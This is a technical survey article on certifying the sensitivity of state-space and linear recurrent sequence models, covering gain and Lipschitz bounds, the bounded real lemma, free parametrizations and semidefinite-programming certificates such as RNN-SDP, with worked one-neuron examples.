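# Lipschitz-bounded state-space and linear recurrent models as alternatives to attention

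## Linear recurrent models, attention and what a sensitivity bound promises

A sequence model takes an ordered list of inputs, such as words, audio samples, image pixels or sensor readings, and returns an output at each position. Sequence models differ mainly in how an early input can affect a late output. A recurrent model keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, called its state, which it updates at every step, and computes its output from that state. A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, keeps a record of every earlier position and computes each output as a weighted average over that record, using a weighting operation called attention.

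State-space models are recurrent models that update their state linearly and do all nonlinear computation separately at each time step. Control engineers have long studied linear recurrences and can compute exactly how strongly one amplifies a disturbance in its input. Several research groups now use that theory to train networks with a proven upper bound on their sensitivity. Most of this work relies on a few definitions and one matrix inequality, which can be checked by hand for a system whose state is a single number.

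### Attention and the linear recurrence

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around this operation:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each position has a query, a key and a value, which are learned linear functions of the input there and form the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. To get the output at one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with every key and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of a key. Without the division, dot products of high-dimensional vectors grow large and the softmax saturates. The softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. In a model that generates text, a mask removes later positions from the average.

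For a sequence of $n$ positions, each a vector of length $d$, an attention layer takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer $n d^2$, according to Vaswani and colleagues. Attention therefore needs a lot of computation on long inputs, but a machine can compute all its positions at once, whereas an ordinary recurrent layer must compute its $n$ steps in order. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) also proves that dot-product attention has no global bound on its sensitivity.

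The recurrent alternative starts from a linear time-invariant (LTI) core:

$$x(t+1)=A\,x(t)+B\,u(t),\qquad y(t)=C\,x(t)+D\,u(t)$$

Here $u(t)$ is the input at step $t$, $x(t)$ the hidden state and $y(t)$ the output. "Time-invariant" means that the four matrices depend on neither $t$ nor the input. Newer models such as Mamba do not meet this condition. The smallest interesting case, with one number as its state, is $x(t+1)=0.9\,x(t)+u(t)$ with $y(t)=x(t)$. The state is a running total that loses a tenth of its value at every step.

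If the state starts at zero, repeated substitution gives

$$y(t)=D\,u(t)+\sum_{j=1}^{t} C A^{j-1}B\;u(t-j)$$

so an input from $j$ steps ago reaches the output through the power $A^{j-1}$. These powers decide everything about memory. When all eigenvalues of $A$ are well inside the unit circle, old inputs vanish quickly; when one lies outside it, the state can blow up. Long memory needs eigenvalues just inside the circle, and such eigenvalues also produce the large amplification computed further down.

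A state-space layer is a linear time-invariant (LTI) core followed by a nonlinearity at each time step. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain form $y(t)=\sigma(Cx(t)+Du(t))$, where $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate and has a slope between 0 and 1. The usual example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Other designs replace $\sigma$ with a small neural network and add a skip connection, which passes the layer's input on unchanged. A deep model stacks several such layers.

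S4, introduced in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021), made the idea popular. It converts a differential equation, $x'(t)=Ax(t)+Bu(t)$, to a recurrence with a chosen step size. Such layers perform badly with a random $A$. Earlier work had found that a matrix derived so that the state stores a compressed history of the input raised accuracy on handwritten digits read pixel by pixel from 60% to 98%, but using that matrix at scale took too much computation. S4 reduces the computation by splitting the matrix into a normal matrix plus a low-rank correction. Because the sum above is a convolution, S4 can also use fast Fourier transforms to compute it in parallel during training, while still running as a recurrence with little computation per step when it generates output. S4 reached 88% on Path-X, a yes-or-no task over sequences of 16,384 steps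 on which every earlier model had scored at chance.

How much of this machinery is necessary? Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, approached the question from the other side, by taking an old-fashioned recurrent network and changing one thing at a time. Their tests came from the Long Range Arena, a benchmark built around long inputs. Deleting the nonlinearity inside the recurrence raised accuracy on one of its tasks, ListOps, from 43.9% to 50.4%. Making $A$ diagonal, with complex entries, cut training time by a factor of about 8 against a dense network with ReLUs. The change that matters most for stability was to write each eigenvalue as

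$$\lambda=\exp(-e^{\nu}+i\theta)$$

where $\nu$ and $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. Since $e^{\nu}$ is positive whatever $\nu$ is, $|\lambda|$ stays below 1 throughout. On Pathfinder, a shorter relative of Path-X, an exponential form without this guarantee scored 65.4% and the stable form 93.5%. With a rescaling of the input and a careful starting point, the resulting layer, the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), reached 94.2% on Path-X. So the differential equation is dispensable; linearity and control over the eigenvalues seem to do most of the work.

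Diagonal matrices matter for speed because of an algorithm called parallel scan. One step of the recurrence is a map $x\mapsto Ax+b$, with $b=Bu(t)$. Applying $x\mapsto A_1x+b_1$ and then $x\mapsto A_2x+b_2$ gives

$$x\mapsto (A_2A_1)\,x+(A_2b_1+b_2)$$

which has the same form as a single step. Composition is associative, so a machine need not start at the beginning. It can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on; fourteen doublings cover 16,384 steps. A nonlinear recurrence offers no such shortcut, because the composition of two nonlinear steps has no compact form. Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, used the method to speed up recurrent networks by up to 9 times and trained one on sequences of a million steps.

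Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) point out in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* that each merge multiplies two state matrices to form $A_2A_1$. For a state of size $P$, this takes on the order of $P^3$ operations if the matrices are dense and only $P$ if they are diagonal. At $P=256$, that is about 17 million multiplications compared with 256. Almost every matrix can be made diagonal by a change of state coordinates, which leaves the input-output behaviour unchanged, so in principle diagonal models lose almost nothing. This is no longer guaranteed when a model must also meet a sensitivity bound, and some certified models have dense state matrices and must be run step by step.

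### Gain, Lipschitz bound and contraction

All the bounds in this field measure a sequence as a single long vector. The norm of an input sequence is

$$\|u\|=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t |u(t)|^2}$$

and engineers call its square the energy. The convention has consequences that are easy to overlook. A change of 0.01 at each of 10,000 steps has norm $\sqrt{10{,}000\times 0.0001}=1$, the same as a change of 1 at a single step. If every step may shift by up to $\varepsilon$, the norm of the whole disturbance can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. A guarantee stated for a fixed norm therefore covers smaller and smaller changes per step as sequences grow longer.

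The L2 gain of a model $f$ is the largest ratio of output norm to input norm over all input sequences. Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025), in *L2RU*, define it as the smallest $\gamma$ for which $\|f(u)\|\le\gamma\|u\|$ always holds, with the state starting at zero. A Lipschitz bound $L$ compares two inputs instead of measuring one:

$$\|f(u)-f(v)\|\le L\,\|u-v\|\quad\text{for all } u, v$$

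Control theorists call a Lipschitz bound an incremental gain bound. For a linear system, it is the same as an ordinary gain bound because $f(u)-f(v)=f(u-v)$. A nonlinear system, however, can have a finite gain but no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, a memoryless rule that outputs $u(t)$ when $u(t)\ge 1$ and 0 otherwise has gain 1, because its output is never larger in magnitude than its input. But raising one input from 0.999 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 1, and the same jump occurs however close to 1 the input starts, so no finite $L$ is large enough. In *Kernel-based models for system analysis*, van Waarde and Sepulchre (2021) explain that an ordinary gain limits departures from one specific trajectory, here the all-zero one, while an incremental gain limits departures from any trajectory. Robustness to small changes of a real input requires a bound on departures from arbitrary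 trajectories, which the Lipschitz bound provides.

Contraction concerns the starting state. By the definition in Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, a model is contracting if two runs on the same input, started at states $a$ and $b$, satisfy

$$|x^a(t)-x^b(t)|\le K\alpha^t\,|a-b|$$

for some $K>0$ and some $\alpha$ in $[0,1)$. In the running example the gap shrinks by a factor 0.9 per step, whatever the input, and falls below 1% of its original size after 44 steps. (The word has another use in analysis. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, apply "contraction map" to any function whose Lipschitz constant is below 1, which is a different property.)

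Four small systems show that none of these properties can stand in for the others:

| System | L2 gain | Lipschitz bound | Contracting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x(t+1)=0.9x(t)+u(t)$, $y=x$ | 10 | 10 | yes |
| $y=u$ if $u\ge1$, otherwise 0 | 1 | none | no state to contract |
| $x(t+1)=0.5x(t)+u(t)^2$, $y=x$ | none | none | yes |
| $x(t+1)=x(t)$, $y=u$ | 1 | 1 | no |

In the third system, differences between starting states halve at every step, but a constant input $c$ drives the state toward $2c^2$, and the ratio of output to input grows without limit as $c$ increases. In the last, the state never changes and the output does not depend on it. The example is artificial, but it shows why papers that aim to establish both stability and robustness prove them separately.

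The 10 in the first row comes from a constant input. If $u(t)=1$ forever, the state climbs toward the value that satisfies $x=0.9x+1$, which is $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The ratio of output norm to input norm is 9.2 over 100 steps and 9.99 over 10,000 steps, and it never quite reaches 10. A single spike of size 1 produces outputs of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, with a combined norm of only 2.29. The shift of 0.01 at each of 10,000 steps also has norm 1, but it produces an output norm of 9.99, which is close to the worst that any disturbance of norm 1 can do to this system.

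This is also why the LRU has no useful sensitivity guarantee. It is always stable, but stability only ensures that the gain is finite and doesn't limit its size. Orvieto and colleagues noticed that states blow up when eigenvalues approach the unit circle, so they rescale the input by $\sqrt{1-|\lambda|^2}$ at the start of training. This brings the average amplification of random noise to 1, but the worst-case gain is still 4.4 with $\lambda=0.9$ and 14.1 with $\lambda=0.99$. Training can then change the scale freely.

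### Storage functions and the bounded real lemma

Simulating inputs can only ever show that a gain is at least so large. To prove that it is at most so large, for all of the infinitely many possible inputs, control theorists use an accounting argument that goes back to Jan Willems. Ball, Groenewald and ter Horst (2018), in *Standard versus Bounded Real Lemma with infinite-dimensional state space II*, set it out for discrete time. One looks for a storage function $E(x)\ge 0$, with $E(0)=0$, to be read as the energy held in the state $x$. The system is dissipative if the stored energy never rises by more than the energy supplied from outside. For a gain bound $\gamma$ the right supply is $\gamma^2|u|^2-|y|^2$, so the condition reads

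$$E(x(t+1))-E(x(t))\le \gamma^2|u(t)|^2-|y(t)|^2$$

When we sum this inequality over all steps from 0 to $T$, everything on the left cancels except the last stored energy minus the first. The first is zero if the state starts at zero, and the last cannot be negative, so $\sum|y|^2\le\gamma^2\sum|u|^2$. Proving the one-step inequality is therefore enough to prove this gain bound for entire sequences.

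For an LTI core a quadratic storage function $E(x)=x^{\top}Px$, with $P$ a positive definite matrix, always suffices when the bound is true with a little room to spare. Substituting the recurrence into the one-step inequality then gives the bounded real lemma. In the form that Massai and colleagues use, an LTI system has L2 gain below $\gamma$ exactly when some $P\succ0$ satisfies

$$\begin{bmatrix}M_{xx}&M_{xu}\\ M_{xu}^{\top}&M_{uu}\end{bmatrix}\prec0$$

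where $\prec0$ means negative definite and the blocks collect the terms in the state, in the input and in the product of the two:

$$M_{xx}=C^{\top}C+A^{\top}PA-P,\qquad M_{uu}=D^{\top}D+B^{\top}PB-\gamma^2 I,\qquad M_{xu}=C^{\top}D+A^{\top}PB$$

The lemma is valuable because its condition is both necessary and sufficient, so a finite matrix test is equivalent to checking the bound over the infinite set of inputs. The unknown $P$ enters the test linearly, so standard solvers can search for it.

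Put in the running example: $A=0.9$, $B=C=1$, $D=0$. With $P$ a single number, the matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix}1-0.19P & 0.9P\\ 0.9P & P-\gamma^2\end{bmatrix}$$

At $\gamma=10$ and $P=10$ its entries are $-0.9$, $9$, $9$ and $-90$, and the determinant is $81-81=0$. The matrix is negative semidefinite but not negative definite, so the inequality holds with equality in one direction. That is what should happen at the exact gain. The strict version of the lemma covers every $\gamma$ above 10, and at $\gamma=10$ itself one needs the non-strict version, which Ball and colleagues state for systems without redundant states. For general $P$ the determinant at $\gamma=10$ works out to $-(P-10)^2$, so 10 is the only value of $P$ that passes. At $\gamma=9$ no $P$ works at all. (The scale of $P$ varies between texts. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) prints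 an equivalent condition in which the same certificate appears as $P=1$.)

The energy account is even more transparent. With $E(x)=10x^2$, the supplied energy minus the rise in stored energy is

$$\left(100u^2-x^2\right)-\left(10(0.9x+u)^2-10x^2\right)=0.9\,(x-10u)^2$$

which is never negative. It vanishes only when $x=10u$, and that is the state into which a constant input drives the system. So the proof is tight on precisely the input that produces the gain of 10.

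For nonlinear models the same accounting works with differences between two runs. Revay and colleagues use a general template with three matrices, $Q$, $S$ and $R$ (this $Q$ has nothing to do with the queries of attention). Write $\Delta y$ and $\Delta u$ for the differences between the outputs and inputs of two runs that start from states $a$ and $b$. The model satisfies the incremental quadratic constraint $(Q,S,R)$ if, for every $T$,

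$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(\Delta y(t)^{\top}Q\,\Delta y(t)+2\,\Delta u(t)^{\top}S\,\Delta y(t)+\Delta u(t)^{\top}R\,\Delta u(t)\Big)\ge -d(a,b)$$

where the allowance $d(a,b)$ for unequal starting states is zero when $a=b$. Choose $Q=-\tfrac1\gamma I$, $S=0$ and $R=\gamma I$, and the condition for equal starts becomes $\sum|\Delta y|^2\le\gamma^2\sum|\Delta u|^2$, a Lipschitz bound of $\gamma$. Choose $Q=0$, $S=I$ and $R=-2\nu I$, with $\nu\ge0$, and it becomes incremental passivity, a property that robot controllers rely on for stable contact with their surroundings.

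A third choice, $Q=-2I$, $S=I$, $R=0$, describes ReLU. When its input moves by $\Delta v$, its output moves in the same direction by an amount $\Delta w$ that is no larger, so $\Delta w\,\Delta v\ge(\Delta w)^2$. A proof about a whole network can then replace the ReLU with this inequality. The proof covers every function that satisfies the inequality, including any whose slope stays between 0 and 1, so its bound for a particular network may be higher than necessary.

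### What a bound is good for

A proved upper bound on sensitivity, valid for every input in a stated set, is a certificate. Its most common use is in classification. A classifier computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest. Let the margin $m$ be the winning score minus the runner-up, and suppose the map from input to scores has Lipschitz bound $L$. If the input moves by a distance $\delta$, the vector of scores moves by at most $L\delta$. The gap closes fastest when the winner falls and the rival rises by equal amounts, each at most $L\delta/\sqrt2$, so it shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,L\delta$. The answer therefore cannot change while

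$$\delta<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

This is the certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks of this type, that it takes little computation, because one ordinary run of the model gives the margin and $L$ is known beforehand. With $m=3$ and $L=10$, the radius is 0.21. For an input of 10,000 steps, that allows a uniform change of about 0.002 per step. Multiplying all scores by a constant does not increase the radius, because the margin and $L$ grow by the same factor, so training has to raise the margin relative to $L$.

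Brau and colleagues also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network can be hard to fool without anyone being able to prove it, and a linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have tiny margins. A certificate also doesn't show that a prediction is correct. If a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for every input nearby.

A certificate can also be correct but too loose to be of much use. Revay and colleagues note that the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute even for feedforward networks, so people use upper bounds instead. The easiest is the product rule, which multiplies the bounds of the individual layers. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has Lipschitz constant 10, so the product rule gives 100, but the two together leave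 every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The looseness of a certificate is the ratio of the certified bound to the largest sensitivity found, which is 100 here, and it shrinks the certified radius by the same factor.

Control engineers have a different reason to care about gains. When the output of a model feeds back into its own input, through a controller or a physical machine, errors can go around the loop and grow. Let $f$ be the model and $g$ whatever sits on the return path, with gains $\gamma_f$ and $\gamma_g$, and let $r$ be an outside signal, so that $u=r+g(y)$ and $y=f(u)$. Then

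$$\|u\|\le\|r\|+\gamma_g\gamma_f\,\|u\|$$

and if $\gamma_f\gamma_g<1$, rearranging gives $\|u\|\le\|r\|/(1-\gamma_f\gamma_g)$. The inequality holds over the first $T$ steps with the same constants for every $T$, so the signals in the loop can never run away. This is the small-gain theorem, part of the input-output analysis that van Waarde and Sepulchre trace to George Zames and others in the 1960s. With Lipschitz bounds in place of gains, the same steps limit how far apart two different disturbances can drive the loop.

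The test never passes an unstable loop, but it often fails stable ones. Closing the loop around the running example with $g(y)=ky$ gives the recurrence $x(t+1)=(0.9+k)\,x(t)+r(t)$, which is stable for every $k$ between $-1.9$ and $0.1$. The theorem guarantees stability only for $|k|<0.1$. That limit is exact when the feedback reinforces the state, but it also excludes $k=-0.5$, which would make the state decay faster. This happens because a gain measures how large a response can be, not its sign or timing. In return, the engineer needs to know only one number about each component, which suits a neural network whose behaviour nobody can write down in closed form.

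### Building the bound into the weights

Gradient descent does not by itself keep a model's gain within a bound. Suppose the gain of the one-state model $x(t+1)=a\,x(t)+b\,u(t)$, $y=x$, must not exceed 10. The gain is $|b|/(1-|a|)$, which equals 10 at $a=0.9$ and $b=1$. An update that moves $a$ to 0.91 raises it to 11.1.

Constrained training deals with this by adding the matrix inequality to the optimization problem. During or after each update, a solver must find weights and a matrix $P$ that together satisfy the inequality. Revay and colleagues report that their earlier work with interior-point methods required barrier-function gradients, line searches, and nested loops. They also report that methods that solve matrix inequalities at every iteration have remained limited to fairly small networks.

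A free parametrization removes the constraint by changing what the optimizer adjusts. In the one-state case, let training work on two unrestricted numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and compute the weights from them:

$$a=\tanh\alpha,\qquad b=\gamma\,(1-|a|)\tanh\beta$$

Since $\tanh$ lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$, every choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives a stable model with gain below $\gamma$. Any standard optimizer can update $\alpha$ and $\beta$ without checks or projections, and the bound holds throughout training. An update that raises $a$ to 0.91 now also shrinks the largest available $b$. The LRU's formula for $\lambda$ is a free parametrization too, but it guarantees only stability, not a gain below $\gamma$.

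Massai and colleagues define a parametrization as free if it is defined and differentiable for almost every choice of the underlying numbers, which allows for harmless exceptions such as the kink of $|a|$ at $\alpha=0$. It is complete if it also reaches almost every model that meets the bound. The two-number recipe above is both, since any $a$ with $|a|<1$ and any $b$ with $|b|<\gamma(1-|a|)$ come from some $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Having both properties is much harder with many states. If a map is free but incomplete, training may miss a good model that meets the bound because no choice of the numbers produces it.

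## Bounding a trained recurrent network by semidefinite programming (RNN-SDP)

A free parametrization only helps if it is chosen before training. For a network that is already trained, the remaining option is to keep the weights fixed and search for a certificate that proves a bound. This is easier than constrained training, where the weights and certificate are both unknown and their products in the matrix inequality make the problem nonconvex, as Revay and colleagues point out. With the weights fixed, only the certificate is unknown, and it enters the inequality linearly.

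Semidefinite programming is a leading tool for finding a Lipschitz bound, according to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026). It minimizes a linear function of its unknowns while keeping a matrix that depends linearly on them negative semidefinite.

### One neuron with feedback

The smallest useful example is

$$x(t+1)=\tanh\big(0.5\,x(t)+u(t)\big),\qquad y(t)=x(t+1)$$

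The tanh sits inside the recurrence, so this is not a state-space layer, and the bounded real lemma does not apply to it. The way around this is to separate the tanh from the linear part and use only one fact about it. Write $v=0.5x+u$ for what enters the tanh and $w$ for what comes out. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so the inequality given earlier for ReLU holds here too. For any two runs,

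$$\Delta w\,(\Delta v-\Delta w)\ge 0$$

A Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ follows if some storage function $P\,\Delta x^2$ satisfies the energy account at every step. The next state and the output both equal $w$, so the account reads

$$(P+1)\,\Delta w^2-P\,\Delta x^2-\gamma^2\Delta u^2\le 0$$

As a statement about three arbitrary numbers this is false. Take $\Delta x=\Delta u=0$ and $\Delta w=1$. But the neuron never produces that combination, because two runs with the same state and the same input have the same output. The slope inequality rules it out, and a multiplier brings the slope inequality into the proof. Choose a number $\lambda\ge0$ and require

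$$(P+1)\,\Delta w^2-P\,\Delta x^2-\gamma^2\Delta u^2+2\lambda\,\Delta w\,(0.5\,\Delta x+\Delta u-\Delta w)\le 0$$

for all triples. The added term is never negative for a triple that the neuron can produce, so the energy account must hold for those triples. For the others it may fail, which does no harm.

With $P=1$, $\lambda=2$ and $\gamma=2$, the left side equals

$$-(\Delta x-\Delta w)^2-(\Delta w-2\,\Delta u)^2$$

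which is never positive. The neuron therefore has a Lipschitz bound of 2. No smaller number works. Both squares vanish when $\Delta x=\Delta w=2\Delta u$, the steady state that a constant input would produce if the tanh were absent. Near zero the tanh almost is absent: a constant input of 0.01 drives the state to 0.019995, and the ratio tends to 2 as the input shrinks. A constant input of 1 drives the state only to about 0.9, because the tanh saturates. A global bound has to cover the most sensitive region, wherever the real inputs happen to lie.

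The choice of multiplier matters a great deal. With $P=1$ and $\lambda=3$ the best provable bound is 2.27, and with $\lambda=1$ there is none at all. Nobody has to guess, though, because the condition is a matrix inequality in the variables $(\Delta x,\Delta u,\Delta w)$:

$$\begin{bmatrix}-P&0&\lambda/2\\0&-\gamma^2&\lambda\\ \lambda/2&\lambda&P+1-2\lambda\end{bmatrix}\preceq 0$$

The unknowns $P$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma^2$ all enter linearly. Minimizing $\gamma^2$ is a semidefinite program, and its solution is $P=1$, $\lambda=2$, $\gamma^2=4$.

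A network with many neurons has one slope inequality per neuron, so $\lambda$ becomes a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with a multiplier for each, and $P$ becomes a full matrix. The semidefinite program is unnecessary for a single neuron, since the geometric series $1+0.5+0.25+\dots$ also gives 2, but it is useful for two. Suppose the second neuron computes $x_2(t+1)=\tanh(u(t))$, the first computes $x_1(t+1)=\tanh(2x_2(t))$, and the output is $x_1(t+1)$. The recurrent weight matrix has norm 2, so multiplying norms step by step gives an error bound that doubles at every step. But each signal passes through the two neurons only once before leaving, and the program certifies every gain above 2.

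The size of the matrix in these examples does not depend on the sequence length. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2022) uses this property for convolutional networks. A convolution over the last $\ell$ inputs is a linear recurrence whose state stores the previous $\ell-1$ inputs, so the paper's inequality does not grow with the length of the signal. The paper also gives each layer its own small inequality, because a single inequality for the whole network is large and consists mostly of zeros.

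### RNN-SDP

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) unroll a standard recurrent network in time. Each new state is a tanh of a linear function of the last state and the current input, so over $N$ steps the network does the same computation as a feedforward network with $N$ layers that share their weights. Their method, RNN-SDP, adapts LipSDP, a semidefinite program that bounds the Lipschitz constant of feedforward networks. Fazlyab and colleagues published LipSDP in 2019, and Luo and colleagues include it in their review.

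The method stacks all inputs and all hidden states $h(0),\dots,h(N)$ into one long vector $z$. A matrix $M$ expresses the claim to be proved, a Lipschitz bound $L$ on the last output:

$$\Delta z^{\top}M\,\Delta z=|\Delta y(N)|^2-L^2\Big(\textstyle\sum_t|\Delta u(t)|^2+|\Delta h(0)|^2\Big)$$

A second matrix $Q$ combines the slope inequalities, with one multiplier for each neuron at each step, so $\Delta z^{\top}Q\,\Delta z\ge0$ for any two actual runs of the network. If $M+Q\preceq0$, then $\Delta z^{\top}M\,\Delta z\le0$ and the bound holds. The solver minimizes $L^2$ subject to this condition, with $L^2$ and the multipliers as variables.

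RNN-SDP makes two unusual choices: it counts the initial state as part of the input, and its $L$ limits only the final output. To cover every output of an $N$-step sequence, Hamelbeck and Schiffer solve $N$ programs, one for each length, and take the largest result. They argue that a ratio over the whole sequence can hide sensitivity. This is true for a single pair of runs, but not for a Lipschitz constant, which is a maximum over all pairs. For example, if two inputs change by 4 and 3 and the two outputs by 5 and 0, the whole-sequence ratio is 1, although the first output moved by 5 in response to a change of 4. The maximum also covers the pair in which the second input does not change, where the ratio is 1.25. The whole-sequence constant is therefore never smaller than the constant for a single output. For the tanh neuron it is 2, while the constant for the last output alone is 1.15. Over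 $N$ steps the difference can reach a factor of $\sqrt N$, so RNN-SDP's numbers are not comparable with the L2 gains that other methods certify.

For the test, Hamelbeck and Schiffer simulated three water tanks, each draining into the next at a rate proportional to the square root of its level. They trained 100 networks on 1,000 sequences of 100 steps to predict the levels from the inflows. A penalty pushed the norm of the recurrent weight matrix below 1, and training continued until it was, because a network that amplifies its own state may have no bound that holds for all sequence lengths. They therefore measured the looseness of the bound only on networks that met this condition.

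They compared the certified values with two searches for bad inputs, one that tried $10^7$ random pairs and one that used gradient ascent from five random starts to adjust both the input and its perturbation. At length 1 the certified bound was less than 1% above the largest value that gradient ascent found. The gap widened with length and settled at about 30%, which would shrink a certified radius by about a quarter. Random search fell further behind gradient ascent as sequences grew, since the worst directions become rare in a large space. Estimating sensitivity by adding noise to long inputs will therefore probably give a number that is too low.

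Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute the 30% gap to the relaxation, which is plausible because the proof lets every neuron take a different slope at every step, and a real tanh network cannot produce most of those combinations. But gradient ascent gives only a lower bound, so some of the gap may come from worse inputs that it missed.

They also tried to tighten the bound using the fact that the inputs are normalized to lie between $-1$ and 1. This limits what can enter each neuron, which narrows the range of slopes the proof must allow. The bound improved by 1.1% on average. The permitted range still contains zero, where tanh is steepest, so the restriction removes little of the sensitive region.

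### Errors in the starting state

Certified and empirical values both fell over roughly the first ten steps and then levelled off. An error in the starting state affects the output most when the output comes right after it, because a contracting network shrinks the error over time. In the worst pairs of long sequences that gradient ascent found, the two inputs were the same until shortly before the end.

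This matters for model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly restarts a model from the latest measurements and simulates a short way ahead to choose its next action. Such a model never gets past the sensitive phase. Hamelbeck and Schiffer object that earlier methods, including recurrent equilibrium networks, ignore it. The objection seems a little too strong. Proofs with a storage function do limit the effect of the starting state, though the size of that allowance is a by-product. For the tanh neuron, adding up the energy account over all steps gives

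$$\sum_t\Delta y(t)^2\le 4\sum_t\Delta u(t)^2+P\,\Delta x(0)^2$$

With $P=1$, the bound on what a starting error of 1 adds to the sum of squared output errors is 1, while the true worst case is one third. Minimizing $\gamma$ does not also minimize $P$, so someone who cares mainly about restarts would have to include $P$ in the objective.

### What the solver can handle

Unrolling the network over $N$ steps makes the matrix in RNN-SDP large. With $m$ inputs and $n$ hidden units, it has $mN+n(N+1)$ rows, or 3,532 for 3 inputs, 32 units and 100 steps. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) reports running out of memory on a 16 GB laptop at a similar scale, with 80 layers of 50 neurons.

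They study a linear system whose update includes the output of a deep feedforward network and an uncertain component, such as an imprecise actuator, which they describe by integral quadratic constraints. As in the tanh example, a storage function keeps the matrix from growing with the number of time steps, but every neuron still adds a row, so the problem grows with the network's depth.

To shrink the program they split the inequality in two. Let $\xi$ be everything that enters the network and $w$ what comes out. One inequality contains the linear system and the uncertain component, the other contains the network, and both share the quadratic form

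$$\Delta\xi^{\top}Y_1\,\Delta\xi+2\,\Delta\xi^{\top}Y_3\,\Delta w+\Delta w^{\top}Y_2\,\Delta w$$

which one of them subtracts and the other adds. With $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ free, nothing is lost. The small-gain theorem is the special case $Y_1=-I$, $Y_3=0$, $Y_2=I/L^2$, which reduces the network to its Lipschitz bound $L$. The cross term $Y_3$ can record the sign of the network's response, which a gain throws away.

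The second step eliminates the hidden layers one at a time from the front, much as in Gaussian elimination. This is possible because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. It requires multipliers for those layers in advance, which a fast Lipschitz estimator supplies. The size of the largest remaining matrix inequality depends on the widths of the last two layers and on the linear system. In an example with a five-state system and 80 layers of 50 neurons, the matrix shrinks from 4,008 rows to 108. Because the multipliers chosen in advance may be poor, the algorithm alternates between updating $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ and updating $Y_1$, for up to ten rounds. If it fails, it returns "unknown", and the bound may still hold.

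The certified gains for the five-state system were as follows, with the best estimator for each method:

| Layers of 50 neurons | 20 | 60 | 100 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 7.76 | 7.68 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Reduced program | 7.91 | 7.75 | 7.98 | 7.72 |
| Small-gain test | 9.82 | 9.20 | 9.72 | 10.29 |

Where the full program runs, the reduced program's bound is within about 3% of the full program's, and the small-gain test's bound is 20 to 30% worse. In a spacecraft docking example, where a tanh network with two 256-unit hidden layers corrects a linear controller, the bound was 1.15 from the full program, 1.23 from the reduced one and 1.79 from the small-gain test.

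Wang and colleagues timed the methods on networks with 20 neurons per layer and up to 120 layers, and the reduced program took about as long as the small-gain test. These times include one check at the final gain value but not the search for that value. At 5,000 layers, only estimators with closed-form updates finished. One that solves a small program for each layer needed more than an hour, and the most accurate one ran out of memory.

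Width remains a problem. Two layers of 4,096 units, a modest width for a language model, would leave more than 8,000 rows, twice the number that was too many for the laptop. This is one reason to prefer models whose gain the designer fixes before training, because they need no solver afterwards.

### Linear models and boxes of inputs

If the whole model is linear, no relaxation is necessary, and one can also measure disturbances in a way that suits long sequences better. Suppose that every coordinate of every input may shift by up to $\delta$. Engineers call this set of inputs a box. The weights that an LTI core gives to past inputs, $h_0=D$ and $h_j=CA^{j-1}B$, are called its impulse response. The worst disturbance gives each shift the sign of its weight, so for a single output and a single input

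$$\max|\Delta y(T)|=\delta\sum_{j}|h_j|$$

With several inputs, the sum also runs over the entries of each $h_j$. *Polyhedral Estimation of L-1 and L-infinity Incremental Gains of Nonlinear Systems* (2022) has the continuous-time version, with an integral in place of the sum.

For $x(t+1)=0.9x(t)+u(t)$ with $y=x$, the weights on past inputs add up to 10, so a shift of up to 0.01 at every step moves any output by at most 0.1, however long the sequence. A Euclidean certificate gives a much looser bound. Over 10,000 steps, these shifts can have a Euclidean norm of 1, so the certificate must cover every disturbance of norm 1. One such disturbance is concentrated on the final steps and moves the last output by 2.29, which no shift of at most 0.01 per step can do.

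Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, computes a box certificate recursively. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit for each state coordinate and pushes both through the recurrence, using the positive and negative entries of $A$ separately. The half-widths $r(t)$ of the intervals then satisfy

$$r(t)=|A|\,r(t-1)+\delta\,|B|\,\mathbf 1$$

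where $|A|$ holds the absolute values of the entries of $A$ and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. If every row of $|A|$ sums to less than 1, the widths converge. Thapliyal calls the resulting output interval exact for every linear model and the row-sum condition the exact threshold for certification.

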